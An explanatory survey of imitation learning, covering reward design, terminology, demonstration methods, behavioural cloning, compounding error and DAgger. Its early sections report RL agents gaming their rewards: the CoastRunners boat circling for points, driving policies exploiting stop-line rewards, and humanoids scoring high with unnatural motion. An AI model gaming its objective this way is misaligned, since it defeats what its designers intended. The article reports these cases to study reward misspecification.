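# Imitation learning, learning from demonstration and apprenticeship learning: specifying an agent's objective by example

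## Why show an agent the task instead of writing a reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns a task from the recorded behaviour of an expert, a person or system that can already do it. The expert need not be perfect. A record of the expert doing the task is called a demonstration. Roboticists often call the approach learning from demonstration, and other researchers call it apprenticeship learning, though the terms do not always mean the same thing. Engineers have used imitation learning to steer cars, fly model helicopters, tie surgical knots and generate text.

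The main alternative to demonstrating a task is to write a numerical score for it and let the agent learn by trial and error how to raise that score. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) contrasts Go and Atari video games, which have an unambiguous score, with driving a car and tying a knot, which a person can demonstrate but would struggle to define a score for. Driving is one of the field's oldest examples, and it is familiar enough to use for explaining the vocabulary.

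### The vocabulary, on a highway

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a small highway simulator that runs at ten steps per second. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, on a three-lane road with room to drive off the road on either side.

The *state* is the situation at one step, here the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. An *action* is one of the agent's choices. Here there are five: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or leave the road on the left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "If there is a car close ahead, move right" is part of a policy. A car that follows a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of its states and actions. Two minutes of driving make a trajectory of 1,200 steps.

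A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. It might give +1 for every step in the right lane and −100 for a collision. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the *return*, and later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a collision ten seconds away weighs about 37 percent as much as a collision now. Traffic is partly random, so the *value* of a policy is defined as its average return. *Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error to increase that value.

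A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state, the starting states, the discount factor and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The car and the road determine most of these components, but somebody has to choose the reward.

### Naming the aims and weighing them

The aims of highway driving are no mystery. Abbeel and Ng list a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. The usual way to turn such a list into a reward is to measure each item as a number, which researchers call a feature, and add the features up with weights:

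R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ₁(s) might be 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is how much that matters compared with everything else. The weights are hard to choose because the designer has to decide, for example, how many lane changes one extra metre of following distance is worth. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for "driving well". They added that the true reward may be easy to state in English (perhaps it is the driver's "personal happiness") and still be useless to an algorithm, which needs it as a function of the state. They reported that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until they get the behaviour they want.

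The reward weights strongly affect how the trained driver behaves. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy that takes ten reward settings as input, then fixed those settings in three ways to get an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver. The aggressive driver collided most, as intended. The cautious one collided no less often than the normal one and gave a markedly less comfortable ride, because its low speed limit forced frequent braking and its wide safety gap needed constant correction. A much simpler reward, covering only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, needed almost no tuning, but the policy trained on it drove uncomfortably and kept poorly to its lane because the reward left out comfort and lane-keeping.

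Even a single aim can be hard to express as a formula. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to write a feature for progress towards the destination. The obvious candidate was the fraction of the route covered at each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. By this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, yet Knox and colleagues would much rather book the second. Obeying the law is even harder to score, because the penalties include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, with no agreed way to convert between them. They suggest pricing everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. They offer this as a direction to explore, not as a finished reward.

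### What hand-written rewards have produced

The best-known failure comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent they trained using the game's score as the reward. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning worked correctly, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that pursuing a high score would lead the agent to finish the race.

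That was ten years ago and in a game, but the pattern persists in driving research. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a written reward and no human driving data. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed tests, but they ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines.

The survey by Knox and colleagues helps show how common bad rewards are, which single anecdotes cannot do. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten had published its full problem specification. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the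 nine rewards give the crashing car the higher return.

The other two do better, but only up to a point. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits out the 20-second limit scores about −1, while a quick crossing scores a little under +1 and a crash slightly below −10. Without discounting, setting off therefore beats waiting as long as the car gets across about five times for each crash. Knox and colleagues converted such break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with American crash statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would beat waiting for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

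These rewards were written for research in simulators, one of them a racing game, and the resulting cars were not meant for real roads. The low penalties also have a practical purpose, because a beginner crashes constantly and will learn to stay put if the penalty for crashing is too large. The experiments in *DriveMind* (2025) support this. A reward made only of penalties produced a car that barely moved, and one with large safety penalties produced comfortable but overly conservative driving. A reward that balanced collisions, speed, lane-keeping and steering produced a car that moved but often wandered from side to side in its lane. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true weight as the policy improves. That seems right, but the designer has to know the true weight.

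All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed a wider group of 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward the same way. They then watched 30 experts design a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward had just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from the task. They tended to judge each situation as good or bad by itself, while the algorithm adds up rewards over the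 whole run. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, for example, the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking.

Language models now do much of this tuning. They write candidate rewards as code, train a policy under each, and revise the rewards based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But of 67 policies trained for a simulated humanoid in the same study, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both authors, did the rating. However, the researchers also scripted two humanoids by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking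 in place, and these earned comparable scores on walking and crawling. This result doesn't depend on the raters' judgment, and because no learning was involved, the fault lies in the benchmark's reward.

### Actions, rewards and the standard of performance

Demonstration looks attractive against this record. Abbeel and Ng point out that people teach a young adult to drive by showing them how, not by reciting a reward function. The survey *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* argues more generally that demonstration is compelling for robots when people can perform the ideal behaviour but can't easily script it or define it as an optimisation problem. OpenAI proposed demonstration as one remedy for the boat-racing agent, reasoning that most people would try to finish the race and an agent that imitated them would too.

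A demonstration may replace any of three things that a designer is trying to specify. The first is the action to take in a given state, such as steering left. The second is the reward, the number that training increases. The third is the standard of performance by which the designer will judge the finished policy. For a car, that standard might be kilometres per collision, the share of trips completed, or the considered opinion of passengers and other road users.

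People often treat the reward and the standard as the same thing. CoastRunners shows the problem with this, since the reward was points for targets and the standard was finishing the race. Still, there can be good reasons for the two to differ. "Arrived without a collision" is a reasonable standard but hard to learn from, because a beginner may never arrive and so never receive any reward. Designers therefore add hints about how to drive, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of their 19 papers, including penalties for leaving the centre of the lane and for changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes also penalises moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the standard textbook, which Booth and colleagues quote, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".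 A shaped reward mixes the two, so unless the designer has written the standard down separately, there is nothing to check the result against.

A demonstration provides evidence about the actions, the reward and the standard without stating any of them. For example, one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations is a two-minute recording of one of them driving in a style they called "nice". The car had no collisions and spent about 60 percent of the time in the right lane, 20 percent in the middle, 13 percent on the left and 7 percent off the road on the right.

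As evidence about actions, the two-minute driving demonstration gives 1,200 examples of what to do, but none for situations that did not come up. As evidence about the reward, it suggests that the driver prefers the right lane. The time off the road could mean that the driver dislikes collisions more than grass, or simply does not mind the grass. As evidence about the standard of performance, it shows that a competent person can drive for two minutes without a collision, but not how bad a collision would have been. Nothing in the data marks the driving as good. A "nasty" demonstration recorded in the same simulator, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, has exactly the same format.

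So a designer who gives up on writing the reward still has to specify what is wanted. They do this partly by choosing the expert and what to record, and partly through the method that draws conclusions from the recording. What can an agent infer about what is wanted from an example of good behaviour?

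## What the three names refer to

Researchers have worked on that question since the 1980s, in communities that chose their names for different reasons. Factory engineers wanted to reprogram robots without writing code. Psychologists studied how children and animals copy others, and machine-learning researchers later wanted a policy for a Markov decision process with no reward function. Their vocabularies have since mixed, so "learning from demonstration" can mean the whole field in one paper and a narrow branch of it in another.

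### Where the names came from

In engineering, the idea began as "programming by demonstration". In 1980s software research, this meant that a user performed a sequence of operations and the computer repeated them, if possible on new data. A macro recorder is the simplest case. *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010) traces the robotics field back to this idea, but adds that robot learning no longer shares its broader aim of creating computer programs in general.

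Manufacturers took up the idea at about the same time because programming robots by hand was tedious and expensive. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes how the early systems worked. An operator steered the robot through the job while the system recorded the positions of the gripper, obstacles and target, and the forces on the object. Software then divided the recording into subgoals joined by simple point-to-point movements, and turned the result into if-then rules using relations such as "close-to" and "in contact". An engineer still had to specify part of the task by hand, by defining these relations numerically, for example how many centimetres counted as close.

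This first wave lost momentum in the late 1980s. Interest returned as researchers built more humanoid robots and looked for ideas in primate neuroscience and child development. According to Billard and colleagues, the more biological label "imitation learning" then replaced "programming by demonstration". They also judged that much of the work at the time they were writing followed nearly the same conceptual approach as the earlier work, and that most of the recent progress had been in the interfaces for teaching.

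Osa and colleagues write that the term "learning from demonstration" became popular after Stefan Schaal and Christopher Atkeson used it in two 1997 papers. Until then, robots had mostly learned the order of steps such as "pick", "move" and "place", and researchers were turning to teaching them the movements themselves. The term did not imply copying in those papers, since Schaal's solo paper examined how reinforcement learning could benefit from a demonstration, and in the joint paper a robot learned a reward function from one.

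Abbeel and Ng brought "apprenticeship learning" into wide use in 2004. They defined it as the task of learning from an expert, and gave "learning by watching", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as other names for it. Their title, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, names the task and then one method for it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng also counted directly copying the expert's actions as apprenticeship learning, and said that most existing work did this. Their own contribution was the IRL method, though, and many later authors use "apprenticeship learning" only for inferring a reward and then training a policy on it with reinforcement learning.

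Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, use the name almost the other way round. They set apprenticeship learning against IRL, as two ways to solve what they call the imitation learning problem. Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy π that makes this gap as small as possible:

average of [ V(expert's policy) − V(π) ]

V is the value of a policy under the expert's true reward, which the learner never sees. IRL looks for a reward R̂ under which the expert's policy is approximately optimal. Apprenticeship learning produces a policy ready to use, while IRL produces a reward that someone must still optimise to get a policy.

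By this definition, a program that simply copies the expert's actions does apprenticeship learning, and Piot and colleagues used one to represent apprenticeship learning in their experiments. They also classify Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as apprenticeship learning because it returns a policy, and describe it as "inspired by IRL". Readers who have the more common meaning of apprenticeship learning in mind will think the experiments compare IRL with itself.

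### The definitions side by side

Surveys have tried to standardize the terms in different ways. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, list more than ten, among them "learning by showing", "assembly plan from observation" and "mimicry", and call usage "often inconsistent or contradictory across articles". They use "learning from demonstration" for all of them. Two surveys from 2025 prefer "imitation learning" as the general term but disagree about what it covers. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat the three names as one framework. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, reserve "learning from demonstration" for cases where the recording includes the expert's actions.

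| Source | Year | General name and definition | What the other names mean there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 2004 | Apprenticeship learning: "the task of learning from an expert" | Imitation learning and learning from demonstration are synonyms |
| Billard and colleagues | 2008 | Programming by demonstration: training a robot by example instead of explicit programming | Imitation learning is a synonym, and the later label |
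| Piot and colleagues | 2013 | Imitation learning: an agent "tries to learn from demonstrations of an expert" | Apprenticeship learning finds a policy; IRL finds a reward |
| Chernova and Thomaz | 2014 | Learning from demonstration: "a policy is derived based on demonstrated data" | Imitation has its psychological meaning: same action, same result, same goal |
| Osa and colleagues | 2018 | Imitation learning: methods that reproduce "desired behavior based on expert demonstrations" | Behavioural cloning replicates the behaviour; IRL learns its hidden objective |
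| *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* | 2020 | Learning from demonstration: robots "acquire new skills by learning to imitate an expert" | Imitation learning is a synonym in one place and means learning by watching in another |
| Burnwal and colleagues | 2025 | Imitation learning: "mimicking an expert's behavior without requiring a reward function" | Learning from demonstration needs recorded actions; learning from observation does not |
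| Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis | 2025 | Imitation learning: acquiring a policy by "observing and imitating" proficient agents | Learning from demonstration and apprenticeship learning name the same framework |

Most of these differences are harmless once a reader knows about them, but the narrow sense of "learning from demonstration" causes more trouble. Burnwal and colleagues write that learning from demonstration requires the expert and the learner to have the same available actions and the same physics, so a robot with a low top speed could not learn from a fast one. That is true of a learner that copies actions. But they also list IRL under learning from demonstration, and with IRL the slow robot could take the reward inferred from the fast one and work out its own best way of collecting it. Piot and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting a reward, because the true reward, unlike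 a fixed policy, may describe the task independently of the machine that performs it.

The meaning of "demonstration" also varies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use it only for data that pair each state with an action, and call a record of states alone "observations". Under these 2025 definitions, Abbeel and Ng's founding paper on apprenticeship learning uses no demonstrations. Its mathematics requires only the sequence of states, because its features, such as the lane or a collision, are properties of states.

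The word "teacher" is also ambiguous. Roboticists use it for the person who demonstrates the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid it because it has another meaning in knowledge distillation, a technique that trains one neural network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). At a crossroads, an imitation learner gets only the expert's choice, "turn right", whereas a distilled student gets the teacher's probabilities, perhaps 80 percent right and 20 percent left, which carry more information about how close the decision was.

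### Mimicking, emulation and imitation

Chernova and Thomaz summarise for roboticists a distinction from psychology that applies across all of these names. *Mimicking* means copying an action without understanding its purpose. *Emulation* means seeing someone produce a result and then producing it by one's own means. *Imitation* means reproducing the action to get the same result.

Suppose a waiter carrying a tray in both hands pushes a door open with one hip. A child who mimics the waiter bumps the door with a hip and may learn only later that this opens doors. A child who emulates the waiter wants the door open and uses a hand. A child who imitates the waiter uses a hip in order to open the door. Which child has learned the right lesson depends on whether the hip mattered or the waiter used it only because both hands were full, and the demonstration does not show this.

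The psychologists' terms separate learners by what they take from the example: the action, the result, or both together with the reason. The engineering names don't make these distinctions. "Imitation learning" covers programs that copy actions with no representation of a goal, which a psychologist would call mimicking, and programs that work out a goal and pursue it in their own way, which is closer to emulation. Calinon's *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* connects behavioural cloning, the direct copying of actions, with mimicry, and inverse optimal control (the control engineers' name for much the same idea as IRL) with emulation.

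The comparison between IRL and emulation is loose, because emulation concerns only a result, such as an open door, while a reward can also score how the agent gets there. In the highway simulator, the reward can include a feature for driving in the right lane as well as one for avoiding collisions. A learner that infers a preference for the right lane has picked up part of the driver's style as well as an outcome. IRL can therefore fall anywhere between emulation and full imitation, depending on the features its designer provides.

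The distinction also has practical uses. Chernova and Thomaz report on work by Cakmak and colleagues, who implemented all three strategies and a simpler one in which the learner is drawn to objects that others handle. All four worked better than unaided exploration, especially when the goal was rarely reached by chance. Which strategy worked best depended on the problem and on what the partner was doing at the time.

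### Getting a demonstration into a robot

In a simulator like Abbeel and Ng's, the person and the program drive the same car with the same five actions. A robot and its human demonstrator seldom match this closely, because the robot's camera does not register changes as a human eye does and its gripper does not apply force as a hand does. Roboticists call the task of translating between the two bodies the correspondence problem, and much of what the robotics literature adds under the name "learning from demonstration" concerns ways to solve or avoid it.

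The most direct way to avoid it is to move the robot's own arm. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher takes hold of the arm and guides it through the task while the robot records its joint angles and forces. The motors often cancel the arm's weight so that it moves easily. The robot can therefore make every recorded movement, and the teacher feels its limits. But Calinon notes that a person can control only a few joints at once this way, which in practice rules out most fast movements. The recordings also include the teacher's jerks and hesitations, and *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* reports that even experts' data often need smoothing. Legged robots and robotic hands are hard to guide this way.

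Teleoperation keeps the advantage of recording on the robot's own sensors, but the teacher controls the robot through a joystick, a screen or a virtual-reality headset. Researchers have used it for helicopters, humanoids, robotic hands and underwater robots. Because the teacher can be anywhere, a laboratory can collect demonstrations from many people over the internet. However, someone has to build the interface, and teachers may need time to learn it.

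The easiest method for the teacher is to do the task with their own body while the robot watches, but this raises the full correspondence problem. In one line of work that Chernova and Thomaz describe, researchers taught drumming and tennis swings to a humanoid with 30 joint movements by recording 35 from a person in a sensor suit. Someone has to decide how to map the 35 onto the 30, and what the robot should do when it can't hold a human pose or would fall over in it. Cameras remove the need for a suit, but the teacher's body may block the view or move too fast to track.

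*Shadowing* lies between teleoperation and watching. The robot follows the teacher's movements as they happen and records its own sensor readings. In an experiment by Hayes and Demiris, one robot followed another of the same design through a maze and learned from what it sensed.

Another approach is to track the objects instead of the teacher. If the robot records only how a block moved, it can plan its own way of moving the block. Psychologists call this emulation. It makes the differences between the robot's body and the teacher's matter much less, but it discards anything important about how the teacher performed the task.

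### Working out what to copy

Choosing between the teacher's hand and the block is an example of the question Billard and colleagues call "what to imitate". The other three questions are how, when and whom to imitate. They say that the last two had received little attention. Most research assumes that someone has already chosen a suitable expert and started recording at the right moment.

One common approach to "what to imitate" uses several demonstrations. Billard and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that learns to move a chess queen forward. The teacher starts with the hand in a different place each time, so the early part of the movement varies, while the last part, near the pieces, stays nearly the same. The robot therefore treats only the last part as essential, and can make the move from a starting position it has not seen. Variation between demonstrations can also show how much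 precision a task requires. In Calinon's example, dropping a bouillon cube into a pot takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. Repeated demonstrations of the two tasks would vary by different amounts, and the robot can use this difference to set how precise its own movements should be.

Features that stay constant across demonstrations can partly show a robot what the teacher wants, but some stay constant for reasons other than importance. A teacher who always reaches for the cup from the left may do so only because they are sitting on that side. To find out, the robot would need a demonstration from another chair, and someone would have to think of providing it.

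After identifying which parts of a skill matter, the robot must determine how much each one matters. Billard and colleagues describe a "metric of imitation performance", a weighted score for how faithfully an attempt reproduces each component of the skill. The robot then searches for the movement with the best score. Hand-written rewards pose the same weighting problem, but here the weights can come from the variation in the data.

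### Learning from states alone

A video of someone driving shows where the car went but not how hard the driver pressed the pedals. Researchers call learning from such data "learning from observation" or "state-only imitation learning". Sometimes the missing actions are easy to recover. If a car in Abbeel and Ng's simulator is in the right lane at one step and moving toward the middle lane at the next, the driver must have chosen to steer to the middle lane. For a robot arm, the forces are much harder to infer from an image.

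A common tool for filling in the missing actions is an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. The learner can train the model on its own experience, where it knows which actions it took, and then use it to guess the expert's actions from the expert's states. It can then copy those guesses as if the expert had recorded them. This works best when the learner and the expert have similar bodies, because it relies on their actions having the same effects.

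When the expert and learner differ, the learner can ignore the expert's actions and try to reach the same states. Burnwal and colleagues sort the cases by how much the two differ. Two robots of the same make may differ because one has a low battery, a worn joint or a heavier load, or is on a slippery floor. The learner may then be unable to follow the expert's exact path from state to state, so methods for this case usually aim only to have it spend about the same share of time in each state as the expert did, in any order. If their bodies differ, or the recording shows the expert from outside rather than from the learner's viewpoint, the states don't match either, and the learner first needs a way to translate between them.

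A person can also convey a plan through states alone, without performing it. Chernova and Thomaz cite work by Ratliff and colleagues, who taught route planning to a rugged outdoor robot by drawing paths on a two-dimensional map of the terrain. The robot's existing motion planner supplied the steering commands, which the drawings did not contain.

### The pendulum that copying could not swing up

The best-known early case of a robot supplying its own actions also helped popularize "learning from demonstration". In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a human-like robot arm learn to swing a pendulum from hanging down to pointing up after watching a demonstration. They found that simply mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough.

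A likely reason is that the arm can control the pendulum only by moving the end it holds, and each movement adds energy only if it comes at the right moment in the swing. A slightly different grip or a small delay in the motors changes the first swing, so the next movement comes at the wrong moment. A person corrects for this without thinking, but a replayed path contains only the corrections that suited the person's pendulum, not the robot's.

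Atkeson and Schaal took two things from two different sources. The demonstration supplied the reward, and the robot's own repeated attempts supplied a model of the task, meaning a way to predict how the pendulum would respond. A planner then combined them to compute a policy. As Abbeel and Ng describe it, the reward was a penalty that grew with the square of the distance from the demonstrated trajectory:

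reward at step t = −(distance from the demonstrated state at step t)²

An error twice as large therefore receives four times the penalty. The robot could move differently from the person if that brought its result closer to the person's. According to Atkeson and Schaal, planning with a learned model in this way let the robot learn quickly.

The robot inferred less about the objective than "learns a reward function" suggests. The researchers chose the form of the reward, and the demonstration supplied the path to follow. Nothing in the formula specifies that the pendulum should end upright, so a different and equally good way of swinging it up would score badly. Abbeel and Ng objected on similar grounds that the method suits only tasks where the aim is to follow the expert's trajectory. It would fail on a highway, where the traffic is different each time and repeating earlier lane changes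 exactly would soon cause a collision.

### Sorting the methods without the names

Since the names are unreliable, it helps to ask of any method what it learns, what it needs from the expert, and whether the learner has to act during training, in the real world or in a simulator. Osa and colleagues give a general formula from which to start. Let q be the distribution of some chosen features of behaviour under the expert's policy, and p the distribution of the same features under the learner's. Imitation learning then commonly means finding the policy that minimises

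D(q, p)

where D measures how different the two distributions are. The features can be joint angles, the positions of objects or the pixels of an image. The choice does much of the work that the psychologists' terms describe. With the teacher's movements as features, the learner mimics; with only the final position of the door, it emulates.

Methods differ in how they bring the two distributions together. Three families account for most of them.

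| Family | What it learns | What it needs from the expert | Does the learner act during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The expert's action in each state | States with actions | No |
| IRL followed by reinforcement learning | A reward, then a policy that collects it | States, often with actions | Usually, to optimise the reward; some versions use fixed data |
| Adversarial imitation | A policy whose behaviour a classifier can't tell from the expert's | States with actions, or states alone | Usually |

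Adversarial imitation has its own row because the surveys disagree about where it belongs. Its best-known form, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a policy against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Osa and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on IRL. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* groups it with methods that learn a policy, rather than with IRL, because it produces no reward function. Both positions are defensible, since the classifier's output acts as a reward during training but is not meant to describe what the expert wanted. Calling it a match in behaviour avoids the dispute. *Recent Advances* also has a category for robots that learn a plan, such as the order in which to lay a table, and leave the individual movements to other software.

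The last column has more exceptions than the others. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify the papers in their survey by whether training uses live interaction or fixed data. None of the behavioural cloning papers uses interaction, while all but one of the papers they label adversarial do. Four of the five IRL papers work from fixed data, even though the classic algorithms alternate between guessing a reward and training a policy on it. Fixed data can also come from sources other than the expert. One of the IRL methods that Piot and colleagues tested also requires recordings of a random policy to contrast with the expert's.

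For a car or a surgical robot, this column can settle the choice of method. An agent that has to practise will make mistakes at first, so its designers need a good simulator or a safe place for it to fail, while behavioural cloning needs only recorded demonstrations.

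## Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning turns a recording of an expert into pairs of states and the actions the expert took in them. A program learns to predict the action from the state, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels from photographs, without modelling why the expert chose each action.

### From recording to policy

The data are recorded state-action pairs, such as those from the "nice" highway driver. The designer chooses a policy class, which is the set of policies that training can select from. For example, a neural network with a fixed layout defines a policy class in which each setting of the weights is one policy.

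Training searches the class for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. The usual way is to minimise the *log loss*:

loss = sum over all recorded steps of log(1 / π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s. If the driver steered right, a policy that gives this action a probability of 80 percent adds 0.22 to the loss, and one that gives it 1 percent adds 4.6. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the policy can output the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising the log loss then means minimising the squared distance between the predicted and recorded numbers. Developers also use the log loss to train language models on example responses.

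The resulting policy is ready to use, but designers usually check it first on recordings kept out of training. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, a low error on these recordings does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. Success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy will encounter.

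### ALVINN, and the view from a metre to the left

This problem was already clear in the method's best-known early case, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one unit for whether the road had looked lighter than its surroundings a moment earlier. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. One output indicated the road's brightness relative to its surroundings, and the other 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction whose unit was most active.

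Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road scenes drawn by a program, because he judged that collecting real images in enough kinds of weather and light would be too difficult. The target for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, rather than a human driver's steering. After 40 passes through the scenes, the network came within two steering units of the target on about 90 percent of new artificial images. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau contrasted the half hour of training with the many months that colleagues had spent tuning conventional vision software to perform about as well.

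The artificial scenes could show the road from any position, including ones a careful driver would avoid. Pomerleau wanted to train the network on a human's driving next, and warned that it would then also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

He dealt with this in a follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990). The new network had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, with about 5,000 connections, down from about 37,000. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the system recorded camera images and steering positions as examples. Software made 14 more images from each one by shifting the view up to 1.25 metres sideways and rotating it up to six degrees, as if the van were somewhere else on the road. It also corrected the steering for each copy so that the displaced van would head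 for the point the driver had been aiming at.

A long straight stretch posed another problem, because the network could forget how to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 examples, and let each batch of 15 new ones replace old ones with similar steering. Five minutes of human driving were enough. Separate networks learned a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and drove for up to half a mile at a time at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour, the most the van could do. (One network had learned to steer by a ditch beside the road, and swerved when it drove the other way.)

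Thus only one of every fifteen examples came directly from the driver, and the rest relied on a rule about where a displaced van should go. The rule is simple and sensible, but someone had to write it, which added a little hand-made specification to a method that is supposed to need none. It also depends on using geometry to calculate how the road looks from a metre to the left, and no similar formula gives the next move for a half-tied surgical knot.

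### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of taking an action the expert would not take, and the task lasts 100 steps. How much this error rate matters depends on what happens after an error.

If the policy recovers immediately, each step has a 1 percent chance of being off course, so an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step in 100 is off course.

If it never recovers, it is on course after t steps only if it has avoided a slip t times in a row, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Adding up the chance of being off course at each step gives

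(1 − 0.99¹) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 37

The same error rate does 37 times as much damage. A cloned policy can easily behave this way, because the 1 percent error rate applies only to states the expert visited. After a mistake, the policy is in a state the expert never visited, where its error rate could be anything. Researchers call this mismatch between the expert's states and the policy's *distribution shift*, and the resulting build-up of errors *compounding error*.

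Doubling the length of a task can nearly quadruple the number of steps a policy spends off course. If a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this is the general pattern. Let H be the horizon, the number of steps in the task, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, without discounting. If the policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε in the expert's own states, then

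V(expert) − V(learner) ≤ H²ε

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this allows a loss of 10, about twice the 4.9 above, because ε is an average over all the steps and the errors may fall at the worst possible time. A policy that makes a mistake at the first step in one run out of ten, and never afterwards, also has an average error rate of 0.001. If it can't recover, it loses the reward for all 100 steps in those runs, an average loss of exactly 10. No smaller loss can therefore be guaranteed from ε alone. With ε = 0.01 the permitted loss is 100, the entire reward, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

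### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the learner's states, the expert can label them instead. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
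2. Run the policy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep whichever policy did best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control the agent part of the time, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that later policies will never visit.

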